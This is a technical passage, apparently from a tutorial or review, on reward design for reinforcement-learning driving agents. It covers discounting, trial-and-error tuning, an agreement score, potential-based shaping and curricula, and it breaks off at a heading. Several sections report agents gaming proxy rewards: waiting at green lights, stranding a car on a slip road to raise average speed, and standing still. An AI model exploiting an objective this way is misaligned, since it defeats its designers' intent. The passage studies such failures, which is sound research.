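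Discounting changes the result again. Knox and colleagues left it out because people don't value the end of a trip less than its beginning, and Knox recommends leaving it out when judging any task that has an end. But the truck learned with a discount factor of 0.99. If the driver is paid to wait, the discounted returns are about −1.38 for waiting, −0.44 for an ideal trip and −612 for a crash halfway, which gives one crash per 1,400 km instead of one per 300 km. A designer should do the calculation twice, once without discounting to check that the reward describes the task properly, and once with it to see what the algorithm will optimise for.

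The training software can also change the reward. Some programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal.

### Tuning by trial and error

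Eight of the research teams in the survey told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained an agent, looked at its driving, changed the weights or terms, and repeated the process until they were satisfied. Other fields seem to work much the same way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning about their latest reward, and 92% had designed it by trial and error.

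But the designer may end up with a reward that suits only one algorithm, one set of training settings and one simulator. Tuning can also make a reward less safe, as the truck example shows. Pathare and colleagues tried multiplying the payment for arrival by 1, 10 and 36, and the truck reliably arrived only with 36. By the calculation above, with the driver paid to wait, that change moves the indifference point from one crash per 300 km to one per 22 km. The agent drove much more safely than that, but anyone who later reused the formula on a harder road would have a reward under which a crash on almost one trip in ten is acceptable.

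Booth and colleagues used a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty to measure the first problem. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

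They compared 5,196 such rewards, training ten agents with each and ranking the rewards by how well the agents stayed fed. Then they changed a training setting and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 scored 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the agent, gave 0.11. A reward's rank in one setting therefore barely predicted its rank in another.

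Experts also had trouble with the game when Booth and colleagues gave 30 of them an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in some layouts, typically when food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 68% had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

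The most common mistake in the study, made by 83% of the experts, was to grade each situation separately and forget that rewards add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these sensible-looking values is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step there. If it leaves for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 at every step until it gets back. Adding up the rewards in a few imagined games would have exposed the problem before any training.

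The game was only a toy and the experts had an hour, but a real driving reward has many more than four numbers to get wrong. Knox and colleagues do accept tuning for shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate from the real objective, and in cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what a good trip is. In the second case, the new reward should reflect only the new opinion.

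### Scoring agreement with human rankings

The checks can find a fault without showing how well the reward does overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trips, or pairs of gambles between trips, and the designer checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. If there are no ties, the score is

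(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The full formula also corrects for ties. Earlier measures by other researchers compared a reward with a known correct one, which a designer seldom has. This one needs only human judgements. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change it.

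In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These three are in the right order. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its average return is 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

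The truck's cost-based reward behaves in the same way when the driver is paid to wait. It scores a perfect 1 when the test covers only arriving, staying parked and crashing. Suppose the designer adds a trip with a 0.5% risk of a crash. That trip's average return is about −4.5 euros, which is better than −6.94 for parking. Most people would refuse that risk on a 2.2 km trip, so the score drops to 0.67. The score therefore depends heavily on which trips the designer chooses, and they should include some with a small risk of a crash.

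Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of choices without the score and 93% with it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners had the harder job of setting the weights from scratch. They tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20% if not. These averages are very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. The score also saved little work, since practitioners who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, against 50 for the others.

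Muslimani and colleagues therefore made a smooth version of the score, called Soft-TAC, that a program can maximise directly. The program learns the reward from the human comparisons, so nobody has to tune weights. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the learned rewards produced more distinct driving styles than rewards from the standard method did. A designer should probably still run the checks on a learned reward, because it can fit the human comparisons and be wrong about trips that nobody compared.

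The number of comparisons needed is unclear. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trips closely matched those based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used a more complicated game, found that it took about 100 comparisons before the score was comfortably better than guessing at predicting which trained agent the judge would prefer. The judge was an AI model that looks at images, not a person.

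The score also gives every mistake the same weight. Twelve trips make 66 pairs, so a reward that gets one pair wrong scores 0.97, even if that pair is a crash ranked above staying parked. A high score therefore can't replace comparing individual trips. It is more useful for choosing between two rewards that both pass the checks.

### When a strict penalty stops the agent learning

Demanding human levels of safety from a reward has a practical drawback. An agent crashes a lot when it starts learning. If the penalty for a crash is very large, driving at its current skill earns less reward than standing still, so the agent learns to stand still. It then gets no practice and never improves.

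The truck's figures support this. The best agent that Pathare and colleagues trained with a cost-based reward had its arrival payment multiplied by 36, and it crashed or left the road on 0.8% of its trips. Under the plain euro amounts, even this agent's driving would have returned about −8.8 euros per trip, which is worse than the −6.94 euros for standing still. Raising the crash price to 250,000 euros would make the gap far larger.

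Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and no reason to weaken the real objective. A penalty chosen to encourage a beginner would have to rise as the agent improved, but the amount of danger people accept on the road doesn't depend on the agent's progress. They suggest starting with an agent that can already drive reasonably well, or using a low crash penalty at first and raising it in steps to its true value. The designer would still judge the agent by the strict reward throughout.

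I think the reply is right about what the reward should be, but it doesn't show that the training will work. Knox and colleagues leave it to later research to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks.

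## Why a reward in real money can fail to teach, and how to repair it

The problem arises even when a crash costs the agent only 1,000 euros. Pathare and colleagues trained a truck on plain costs and revenues, and it averaged about 2 metres per second and rarely reached its destination. The same truck drove well with the speed-and-safety reward.

### The truck experiment

The truck drove in Simulation of Urban Mobility (SUMO), a widely used traffic simulator. On each trip, the cars around it had random starting positions and speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. Between the agent's decisions, a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, set the truck's acceleration ten times a second. SUMO carried out the lane changes, which took four seconds each.

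When the agent controlled its speed directly, it crashed or left the road on 29.4% of trips with the speed-and-safety reward. Letting a formula set the acceleration cut this to 1.6% with the same reward. The rate in the earlier design had been 39% before the agent received the distance to the vehicle ahead as a separate number, even though its other observations already included that distance. So when an agent drives badly, the reward isn't necessarily at fault.

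Pathare and colleagues compared three learning algorithms and used the most consistent one, proximal policy optimisation, for the money rewards. This algorithm runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The table shows how the trained agents drove in the new design.

| Reward | Arrived | Ran out of time | Crashed or left the road | Average speed (m/s) | Running cost per trip (euros) |
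|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and safety | 97.8% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 18.56 | not reported |
| Money, payment × 1 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 3.0% | 2.39 | 6.88 |
| Money, payment × 10 | 1.0% | 96.8% | 2.2% | 1.56 | 6.91 |
| Money, payment × 36 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 18.24 | 3.58 |
| Plain costs and revenues | 2.5% | 91.3% | 6.2% | 2.14 | 6.64 |
| The same, learned in three stages | 7.15% | 83.25% | 9.6% | 2.99 | 6.37 |
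| Costs divided by distance | 73.25% | 23.25% | 3.5% | 14.42 | 4.50 |
| The same, learned in three stages | 73.5% | 23.6% | 2.9% | 14.18 | 4.60 |

The three rows with a multiplied payment still include the small lane-change penalty. The four rows below them leave it out, and each gives the average of five trained agents.

The best agent spends 3.58 euros per trip on electricity and wages, against 3.85 for SUMO's default driver, but neither figure includes crashes. At the reward's price of 1,000 euros per crash, crashing on 0.8% of trips adds 8 euros to the average trip, more than twice the running cost. Pathare and colleagues don't report how often the default driver crashed. If the agent crashed just once more per 3,700 trips than the default driver, that would cancel its saving of 27 cents per trip.

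### Why standing still can pay better than driving

An ideal trip earns only 0.46 euros, which Pathare and colleagues suggest is too little for the agent to learn from. This partly explains why the agent struggled, but the size of the reward matters less than how it compares with the return for doing nothing.

The following calculation is new and rests on three assumptions. First, a truck that stands still costs 500 seconds of the driver's wages, uses no electricity and never crashes. Second, a successful trip matches the best agent's, so it takes 126 seconds and costs 3.58 euros, spread evenly over the trip, and earns the payment of 2.78 euros in the last second. Third, a crash happens halfway through the trip.

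Without discounting, standing still costs 6.94 euros and a successful trip loses only 0.80, so driving is clearly better. But the agents learned with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a euro in the last of the 500 seconds worth less than a cent. This shrinks the wages for standing still from 6.94 to 1.38 euros. The costs of the successful trip come sooner, so they shrink less, from 3.58 to 2.04 euros. The payment comes at the end of the trip and shrinks from 2.78 to 0.79 euros, so the trip as a whole loses 1.25 euros, compared with 1.38 for standing still.

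A successful delivery is therefore only 13 cents better than doing nothing, while a crash halfway costs about 532 euros after discounting. By the indifference formula from the previous section, standing still has the higher return as soon as the truck crashes on more than about 0.025% of its trips, or one in 4,000. Multiplying the payment raises that limit:

| Payment multiplied by | Discounted return of a successful trip (euros) | Crash risk above which standing still is better | Crash rate of the trained agent |
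|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | 0.025% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 5.84 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 36 | 26.33 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

With the plain payment, even the safest agent in the experiment had a crash rate about 30 times too high for driving to be worthwhile. Driving like that agent would have returned about −5.5 euros a trip, compared with −1.38 for standing still. A better learning algorithm might therefore have produced a truck that didn't move.

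The payment multiplied by 10 failed for a different reason. Driving like the safest agent would have returned about 1.5 euros, well above the return for standing still, so training missed a better policy. Even the fully trained speed-and-safety agent crashed on 1.6% of trips, above the 1.3% limit for driving to beat standing still. An agent early in training therefore probably learned to slow down and then got too little practice to improve. With the payment multiplied by 36, the agent could crash on one trip in 20 and still do better by driving, which gave it much more room for mistakes while it learned.

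The assumption that a slow truck never crashes is too generous. The agent with the plain payment averaged 2.39 metres per second and still crashed or left the road on 3% of its trips. Judging by the published averages, its trips that ended early lasted about 150 seconds. If the crashes happened around then, the agent's return was about −8 euros, worse than the −5.5 for driving properly. It had not found the best policy under its reward, which was to stop completely. The calculation explains why the reward favoured slowing down, but not why the agent kept driving slowly and sometimes crashing instead of stopping.

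Discounting is only part of the problem. Without it, the limit would be about 0.6%, still slightly below the best agent's crash rate. But a designer could raise the limit without changing any price by increasing the discount factor, which Pathare and colleagues kept at 0.99 throughout. By the same calculation, a factor of 0.999 gives a limit of about 0.5%, roughly 20 times higher. However, the algorithm then has to account for rewards much further in the future, which usually makes its estimates noisier.

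### Learning the costs in stages

A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that starts with easier ones. Pathare and colleagues created one by building up the reward in three stages while keeping the road the same. They began with the crash penalties and the driver's wage, then added the cost of electricity, and finally added the payment for arriving.

After the first stage of training, the truck arrived on 44.8% of its trips and averaged 11.4 metres per second. Adding the cost of electricity to the reward cut these figures to 10.35% and 3.8 metres per second. The payment was added too late to help, and by the end of training the truck arrived on only 7.15% of trips.

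The discounted costs explain the collapse. In the first stage, a 126-second trip costs 1.00 euro in wages and standing still costs 1.38, so driving is slightly cheaper. The second stage adds electricity, which raises the cost of the trip to 2.04 euros, while standing still costs the same. This stage therefore trained the truck to stop, even if it could drive without ever crashing. The payment in the third stage lowered the cost of a trip to 1.25 euros, but by then the truck had learned to drive very slowly.

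### What the repairs changed

Multiplying the payment by 36 fixed the driving, but it raised the price of a 2.2 km delivery to about 100 euros, which no customer would pay. It also raised the acceptable crash risk under the undiscounted reward from about 0.74% to about 9.5% per trip, so the formula no longer reflects how a haulier views risk.

The formula divides the wage and electricity cost for each one-second step by the number of metres the truck covered in that step. Pathare and colleagues introduced the division because they thought the conflict between saving wages and saving electricity made learning difficult.

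The division removes the conflict by changing what the costs mean. At a steady speed *v*, a trip of length *D* takes *D*/*v* seconds, so a driver paid *W* per second normally costs *W* × *D*/*v*. Dividing each second's wage by *v* turns this into *W* × *D*/*v*², so halving the speed quadruples the wage term instead of doubling it.

The effect on electricity is stranger. With *p* for the price of a joule, the divided electricity cost of a trip adds up to

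*p* × *D* × (1,962/*v* + 2.205 × *v*)

which falls as the truck speeds up, until about 30 metres per second. The truck's top speed is 25, so a term that once discouraged speed now rewards it over the truck's whole range. The table gives totals for a full trip on an empty road.

| Steady speed (m/s) | Wage (euros) | Wage, divided | Electricity (euros) | Electricity, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
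| 5 | 6.11 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 1.22 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.04 |

At 20 metres per second, the division also cuts the costs of a trip from 2.40 to 0.12, while the payment stays at 2.78. This has a similar effect to putting a larger weight on arriving. A truck can also no longer save money by stopping, because the charge per second grows without limit as the speed approaches zero.

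This repair worked only partly. Nearly a quarter of trips still ran out of time, and training in stages made almost no difference. By the earlier calculation, creeping at 2 metres per second would still beat driving with a 3.5% crash rate if a creeping truck never crashed. The truck arrived on 73% of trips, which is another sign that creeping was not that safe.

The rewards that taught the agents to drive the truck were no longer purely monetary. When Pathare and colleagues introduce the formula with only actual costs and revenues, they claim that realistic rewards bring behaviour closer to human expectations. But agents trained directly on that formula reached their destination on only 2.5% of trips, far less often than most people would expect of a truck. In their 2026 study, the same researchers kept the objectives separate instead of adding them into one sum.

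### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra reward can speed up learning, but the agent may learn to collect it instead of doing the task. Klassen (2016) quotes a well-known case from 1998 in the university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

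Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher the more promising the situation is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the extra reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward by moving to a better situation and loses it again by going back.

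The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take a trip with three steps, from *s*₀ through *s*₁ and *s*₂ to *s*₃. Discounting multiplies the second extra reward by γ and the third by γ², so the total is

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂))

The terms γΦ(*s*₁) and γ²Φ(*s*₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so only γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. In the same way, a trip of *N* steps leaves γᴺΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*ₙ is the final situation. If the potential there is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent did on the way. Adding the same amount to every return can't change which policy is best.

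Suppose a road has three stretches and there is no discounting. The potential is 0 at the start, 1 after the first stretch, 2 after the second and 0 at the destination. A truck that drives straight through receives 1, 1 and −2, which add up to 0. A truck that shuttles back and forth over the first stretch receives 1 and −1 in turn, which also add up to 0 over each round trip. If the designer instead gave 1 point for each stretch driven forwards, the shuttling truck would receive a point on every round trip.

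The potential has to be zero wherever a trip ends, including at a crash or when time runs out, and this is easy to forget. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 100 points with a potential of 10 and the other worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent receives 110 for the good ending and 1,000 for the worthless one. Similarly, if the potential isn't set to zero at a crash, a truck whose potential grew with distance could crash just before the destination and keep nearly all the extra reward. A place can keep its normal potential on trips that continue through it.

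Even a mistaken potential leaves the policies in the same order. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this guarantee to let AI models that interpret images supply the potentials. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, so calling it safe requires knowing something more about the task.

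Potential-based shaping does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several basic algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with higher estimates for promising situations. This fits the textbook advice to put knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's starting estimates. The agent gets a head start if the potential is good, but has to unlearn mistakes if it is bad. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the speed of learning can depend on how the potential is defined.

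Details that make no difference in theory can matter with neural networks. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning. One possible reason is that the formula gives an agent that stays where it is (γ − 1)Φ at every step, which is a small penalty if the potential is positive and a small bonus if it is negative. These bonuses and penalties even out by the end of the trip, but an agent that is still learning sees them immediately.

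Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return the agent can expect from each situation onwards, but a designer who knew that exactly would have little need for training, so an estimate is more realistic. The truck's estimate could be the discounted payment minus the discounted costs still to come, which rises from about −1.25 euros at the start to nearly 2.78 just before arrival. The rising potential would then signal progress as the truck drove, instead of leaving it with only costs for two minutes before it received anything.

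But potential-based shaping can't repair a reward that gives the wrong policy a higher return. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that such shaping shifts the average return of every policy by the same amount. With the plain payment, standing still returns about 4 euros more than driving like the safest agent, with or without shaping. Shaping could help there only if training with it made the truck much safer than any agent in the experiment. It looks more promising with the payment multiplied by 10, where driving well already had the higher return but the agent failed to discover it. Pathare and colleagues didn't try shaping in either case.

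### Starting from a competent driver

Knox and colleagues suggested starting with an agent that can already drive reasonably well. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. An agent can first learn to imitate an expert and then improve by trial and error, so it needs less driving when rewards are sparse. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or an earlier agent.

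This changes only the starting point, so the reward keeps its meaning and the best policy stays the same. Some methods also penalise the agent for departing from the expert's behaviour. That penalty is an extra reward term without the guarantee above, so it can change the best policy while it remains. Li and colleagues also warn that knowledge from a poorly matched task can make learning worse.

Starting with a competent driver doesn't guarantee that training will end with one either. SUMO's default driver would be an obvious starting point for the truck. It costs 3.85 euros a trip, so without discounting it loses 1.07 euros after the payment, far less than the 6.94 lost by standing still. But with a discount factor of 0.99, and assuming its trips also take 126 seconds, it loses about 1.40 euros even if it never crashes, slightly more than the 1.38 lost by standing still. Training on that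 reward could gradually teach the driver to stand still, so the designer would need to correct the discount factor or the freight rate first.

### Help that fades away

A designer can also give the agent guidance and then withdraw it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for advice that is hard to write as a potential, such as "move right or down". The agent learns one set of estimates from the real reward and another from the advice, and uses both to choose actions. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, and the advice is never added to the real reward.

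Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a tiny grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal, and the agent still learned the shortest route. With good advice, agents learned faster than unaided ones on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers withdrew the bad advice over 5 attempts and the good advice over 50 because those settings worked best. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would find it harder to choose how quickly to withdraw it.

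The same researchers found a mistake in an earlier method that turned advice into a potential while the agent learned. With the bad adviser on the tiny grid, the agent failed to settle on the shortest route, although the method's inventors had believed that it couldn't change the best policy. A corrected version was safe, but an agent using it learned more slowly than one with no advice, even when the advice was good. Bahrpeyma explains that potentials can change during training, but only under strict conditions. Each extra reward must use the potential that applied when the agent left one situation and the one that applied when it reached the next, so that the terms still cancel.

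With fading, the agent finishes training on the original reward, which is an advantage only if the right policy scores highest under that reward. If a designer trained the truck with the payment multiplied by 36 and then gradually reduced it to the real amount, standing still would again score highest unless the truck had become much safer in the meantime.

The order in which training introduces the reward terms also matters. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) trained simulated robots in two stages. The robots first learned the task, and when their progress levelled off, the reward began to include terms for qualities such as smooth movement and low effort. This is nearly the reverse of the truck's curriculum, which began with costs and added the payment for arriving last.

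On four tasks in which a robot arm handled objects, training in two stages raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% when the extra terms made up a quarter of the reward. On a task in which a mobile robot had to reach a goal, the success rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. The timing of the switch hardly mattered as long as the first stage was long enough for the robot to learn the task. Changing the reward gradually worked slightly better than changing it at once.

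This is encouraging for training a truck to deliver first and economise later, but the method has no guarantee like the one for potentials. The robots still had to optimise the full reward eventually. When the extra terms made up three quarters of that reward, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the first stage.

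## How to choose a proxy reward, and how proxies fail

The truck learned to drive well from points for speed and safety, and badly from plain costs and revenues. This seems to favour proxies such as speed points, but agents trained on other proxies have learned to wait at green lights or stand still at the entrance to a motorway. Designers therefore need a way to tell good proxies from bad ones.

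Driving rewards mostly use two kinds of proxy. One is a dense reward that adds up a few points at every step for signs of good driving (the right speed, a central position in the lane and the right heading). The other is a simple measure of the outcome, such as the share of the route the car completes.

Proxy rewards work best when the agent has little practice, because it finds out at once whether an action was good. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a simulated car for its speed, lane position, heading and stability. It added points from an AI model that compares the scene with written descriptions of danger and of good driving. After a million training steps, the car completed 98% of its routes in its training town with almost no collisions.

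A simple outcome measure leaves the agent free to find its own way of driving, and it has fewer terms to balance or exploit. But it gives the agent little guidance early in training.

### One reward for progress

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tested whether enough practice makes up for the missing guidance. They trained cars in the CARLA simulator with this formula:

reward = progress × penalty factors − terminal penalty

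Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step, so a whole trip is worth 100 points. Each penalty factor is 1 while the car obeys a rule and drops towards 0 when the car breaks it. The speeding factor, for example, falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, so a car that is 4 km/h too fast earns half the usual points. Driving on the pavement or against the traffic earns nothing.

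A serious failure, such as a collision, leaving the road, or running a red light or stop sign, ends the trip, so the car can't collect any more points. The terminal penalty also subtracts one point for a collision or running a red light, and nothing for the other failures.

Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles in designing a reward for a driving agent. The total reward is finite, so the agent can't collect points forever. The reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how. And the policy that maximizes the reward also gets the highest possible score on the benchmark researchers use to compare driving agents.

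The formula departs from the second principle in one factor, which shrinks as the car moves away from the middle of its lane. Without this factor, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lane markings. The factor does less harm than a fixed penalty for changing lanes, since it only scales down the points for progress. A car that swerves around a pedestrian loses at most the points for those few moments, but if it hits the pedestrian, it loses every point it could still have earned on the route.

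### More practice reversed the ranking

For comparison, Jaeger and colleagues used the reward from Roach, a popular driving agent from 2021. This reward is the sum of terms for speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate the ideal speed and position at each moment, and the reward is higher the closer the car is to them.

The benchmark has 36 routes of one to two kilometres with staged hazards. An agent's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, so the maximum is 100.

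The learning algorithm averages over a batch of driving experience each time it updates the policy. Bigger batches make the updates less noisy and let many computers gather experience at once, so they matter for large-scale training. The table gives the driving scores for two batch sizes.

| Reward | Batch of 256 steps | Batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of hints | 34 | 2 |
| Progress with penalty factors | 21 | 38 |

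With the larger batch, the car trained on hints stayed parked on many routes, where it still scored well for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that noisy updates had previously helped the agent escape such habits. The car was just beginning to accelerate when training ended, so it might have recovered with more training.

The gap between 38 and 34 is small compared with the differences between training runs, and with the small batch the hints clearly did better. The stronger evidence for the simple reward comes from a longer run, in which the progress reward produced a driving score of 64 after 300 million training steps, with batches of 16,384 and a wider view of the road. Roach with its original training settings scored 22, but it had only 10 million steps. Jaeger and colleagues didn't train an agent on Roach's reward for 300 million steps, so some of the difference comes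 from the extra training.

A rule-based program still did better, with a score of 73. It had advance information that a real car would lack about which hazards the benchmark would stage and with what settings. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4 km/h.

### The car that waited at green lights

Under Roach's rules, the ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there earns all the points for speed without risking a crash. Traffic lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Early in training, some agents learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light, presumably to improve their chances of catching a red one.

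Stopping at a red light is correct, so the hint was right in every situation, but adding up the points caused a problem. Most of the experts who designed rewards for the Hungry Thirsty game made the same mistake.

The progress reward gives no points for waiting, but like most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues checked, it ranks a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked. A new calculation from the published formula, without discounting, gives the crash 49 points and the parked car 0.

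Jaeger and colleagues kept the terminal penalty small so that agents early in training would still drive. Holding an agent to the crash rate of sober 16- and 17-year-olds would require a penalty of about 7.5 million points on a one-kilometre route. The benchmark has a similar fault, since it gives a parked car a driving score of zero.

The third principle doesn't help here because it concerns only the perfect trip, and an agent with a driving score of 64 is far from perfect. The progress reward is good for teaching a car to drive, but it can't be used to judge whether the car is safe enough for the road.

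### Faster traffic and a stranded car

A proxy can also work for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. An agent controlled some of the cars, and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars.

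Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

An invented example shows why this increased the reward. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway, a tenth is about to join, and each has 3 km to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after two minutes. If it stops, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second and arrive 20 seconds sooner. The average speed of the ten rises to 27, even though the tenth car never arrives. The stopped car counts as one zero in the average speed however long it stands there, but it would add to the average journey time with every minute.

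Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in traffic, a simulated epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. Some gave the right outcomes the wrong weights, and some replaced one outcome with another. One measured speed only near where the cars merged.

Five of the nine proxies made the true result worse. In four of those cases, it dropped suddenly as the agents became more capable, so a designer who watched weaker agents would have had little warning. The other four proxies did not make it worse. In the video game, for example, agents that earned points for surviving without shooting also achieved higher game scores.

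### Traffic lights and carbon dioxide

In the motorway experiment, the agents never trained on the true objective. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, compared agents trained on the true objective, minimising carbon dioxide emissions, with agents trained on several common traffic measures as proxies. Each agent controlled a simulated crossing, choosing every five seconds which of two roads had a green light.

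The table gives the correlation between an agent's reward and emissions during training. A value of −1 means that emissions fell whenever the reward rose, which is what a designer wants.

| Reward | Correlation with emissions | What happened to emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.00 | Fell at first, then stayed fairly high |
| High average speed | −0.83 | Fell to a low level |
| Short queues | −0.36 | Fell a little, then stopped falling |
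| Little braking | 0.51 | Did not fall |
| Short queues and little braking | −0.89 | Fell to the lowest level |

Penalising braking backfired, possibly because cars standing in a queue don't brake. Rewarding low emissions directly could not mislead the agent, but the agent learned little from it, much as the truck learned little from plain costs and revenues.

Schumacher and colleagues turned this into two tests. A reward is expressive if it moves with the true objective, and informative if an agent trained on it gets close to the best value of that reward any agent has reached. The emissions reward was expressive but not informative, and the braking reward was informative but not expressive. A reward that isn't expressive needs a different formula, while one that isn't informative may only need better training.

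Neither test predicts which proxies work well together. Queues and braking worked best with equal weights, although each did badly alone. Adding queues to speed made the result worse unless the weight on queues was close to zero.

The experiment was small, with one crossing and about 30 simulated hours of practice per agent. The progress reward in CARLA overtook the hints only with larger batches, so the emissions reward might also improve with more training, but Schumacher and colleagues didn't test that.

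### Training on the benchmark score

A benchmark score is a tempting proxy because other researchers will judge the agent by it. Jaeger and colleagues trained one agent on the score from nuPlan, a simulator that recreates 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. The score includes a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2, multiplied by factors that penalize failures such as collisions.

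The researchers' usual reward multiplies progress by the penalty factors. For this agent, they instead added the terms, weighted in the same ratio as in nuPlan, and doubled the training to a billion steps.

The agent's score rose from 91.3 to 93.9, above the best rule-based planner's 92.8, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. The comfort score improved most, from 89.1 to 97.1. The collision-avoidance score fell slightly, from 97.4 to 97.2, so the overall gain did not come from avoiding more crashes.

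In preliminary tests, a reward of this kind did worse in CARLA. A parked car stays under the speed limit, gives a comfortable ride and is rarely about to hit anything, so it earns 11/16 of the weighted sum. The problem does not show up in nuPlan because each scene starts with the car already moving at the recorded human driver's speed. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this reward only to people who want the highest possible nuPlan score.

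The recorded human drivers score 93.5, just below the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent drives better than people. nuPlan's standard control software follows the recorded path imprecisely, and with exact tracking the humans score 96.4. They lose some of the remaining points for driving slightly over the speed limit. In a version of the test where other cars react, the recorded humans score 80.3, because a recording can't respond to those cars.

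The simple progress reward also had to be fixed in nuPlan. A scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and after finishing, the car could not gain or lose any more points. Agents therefore drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for every step without a serious failure, worth up to 60 of the 100 points.

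### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

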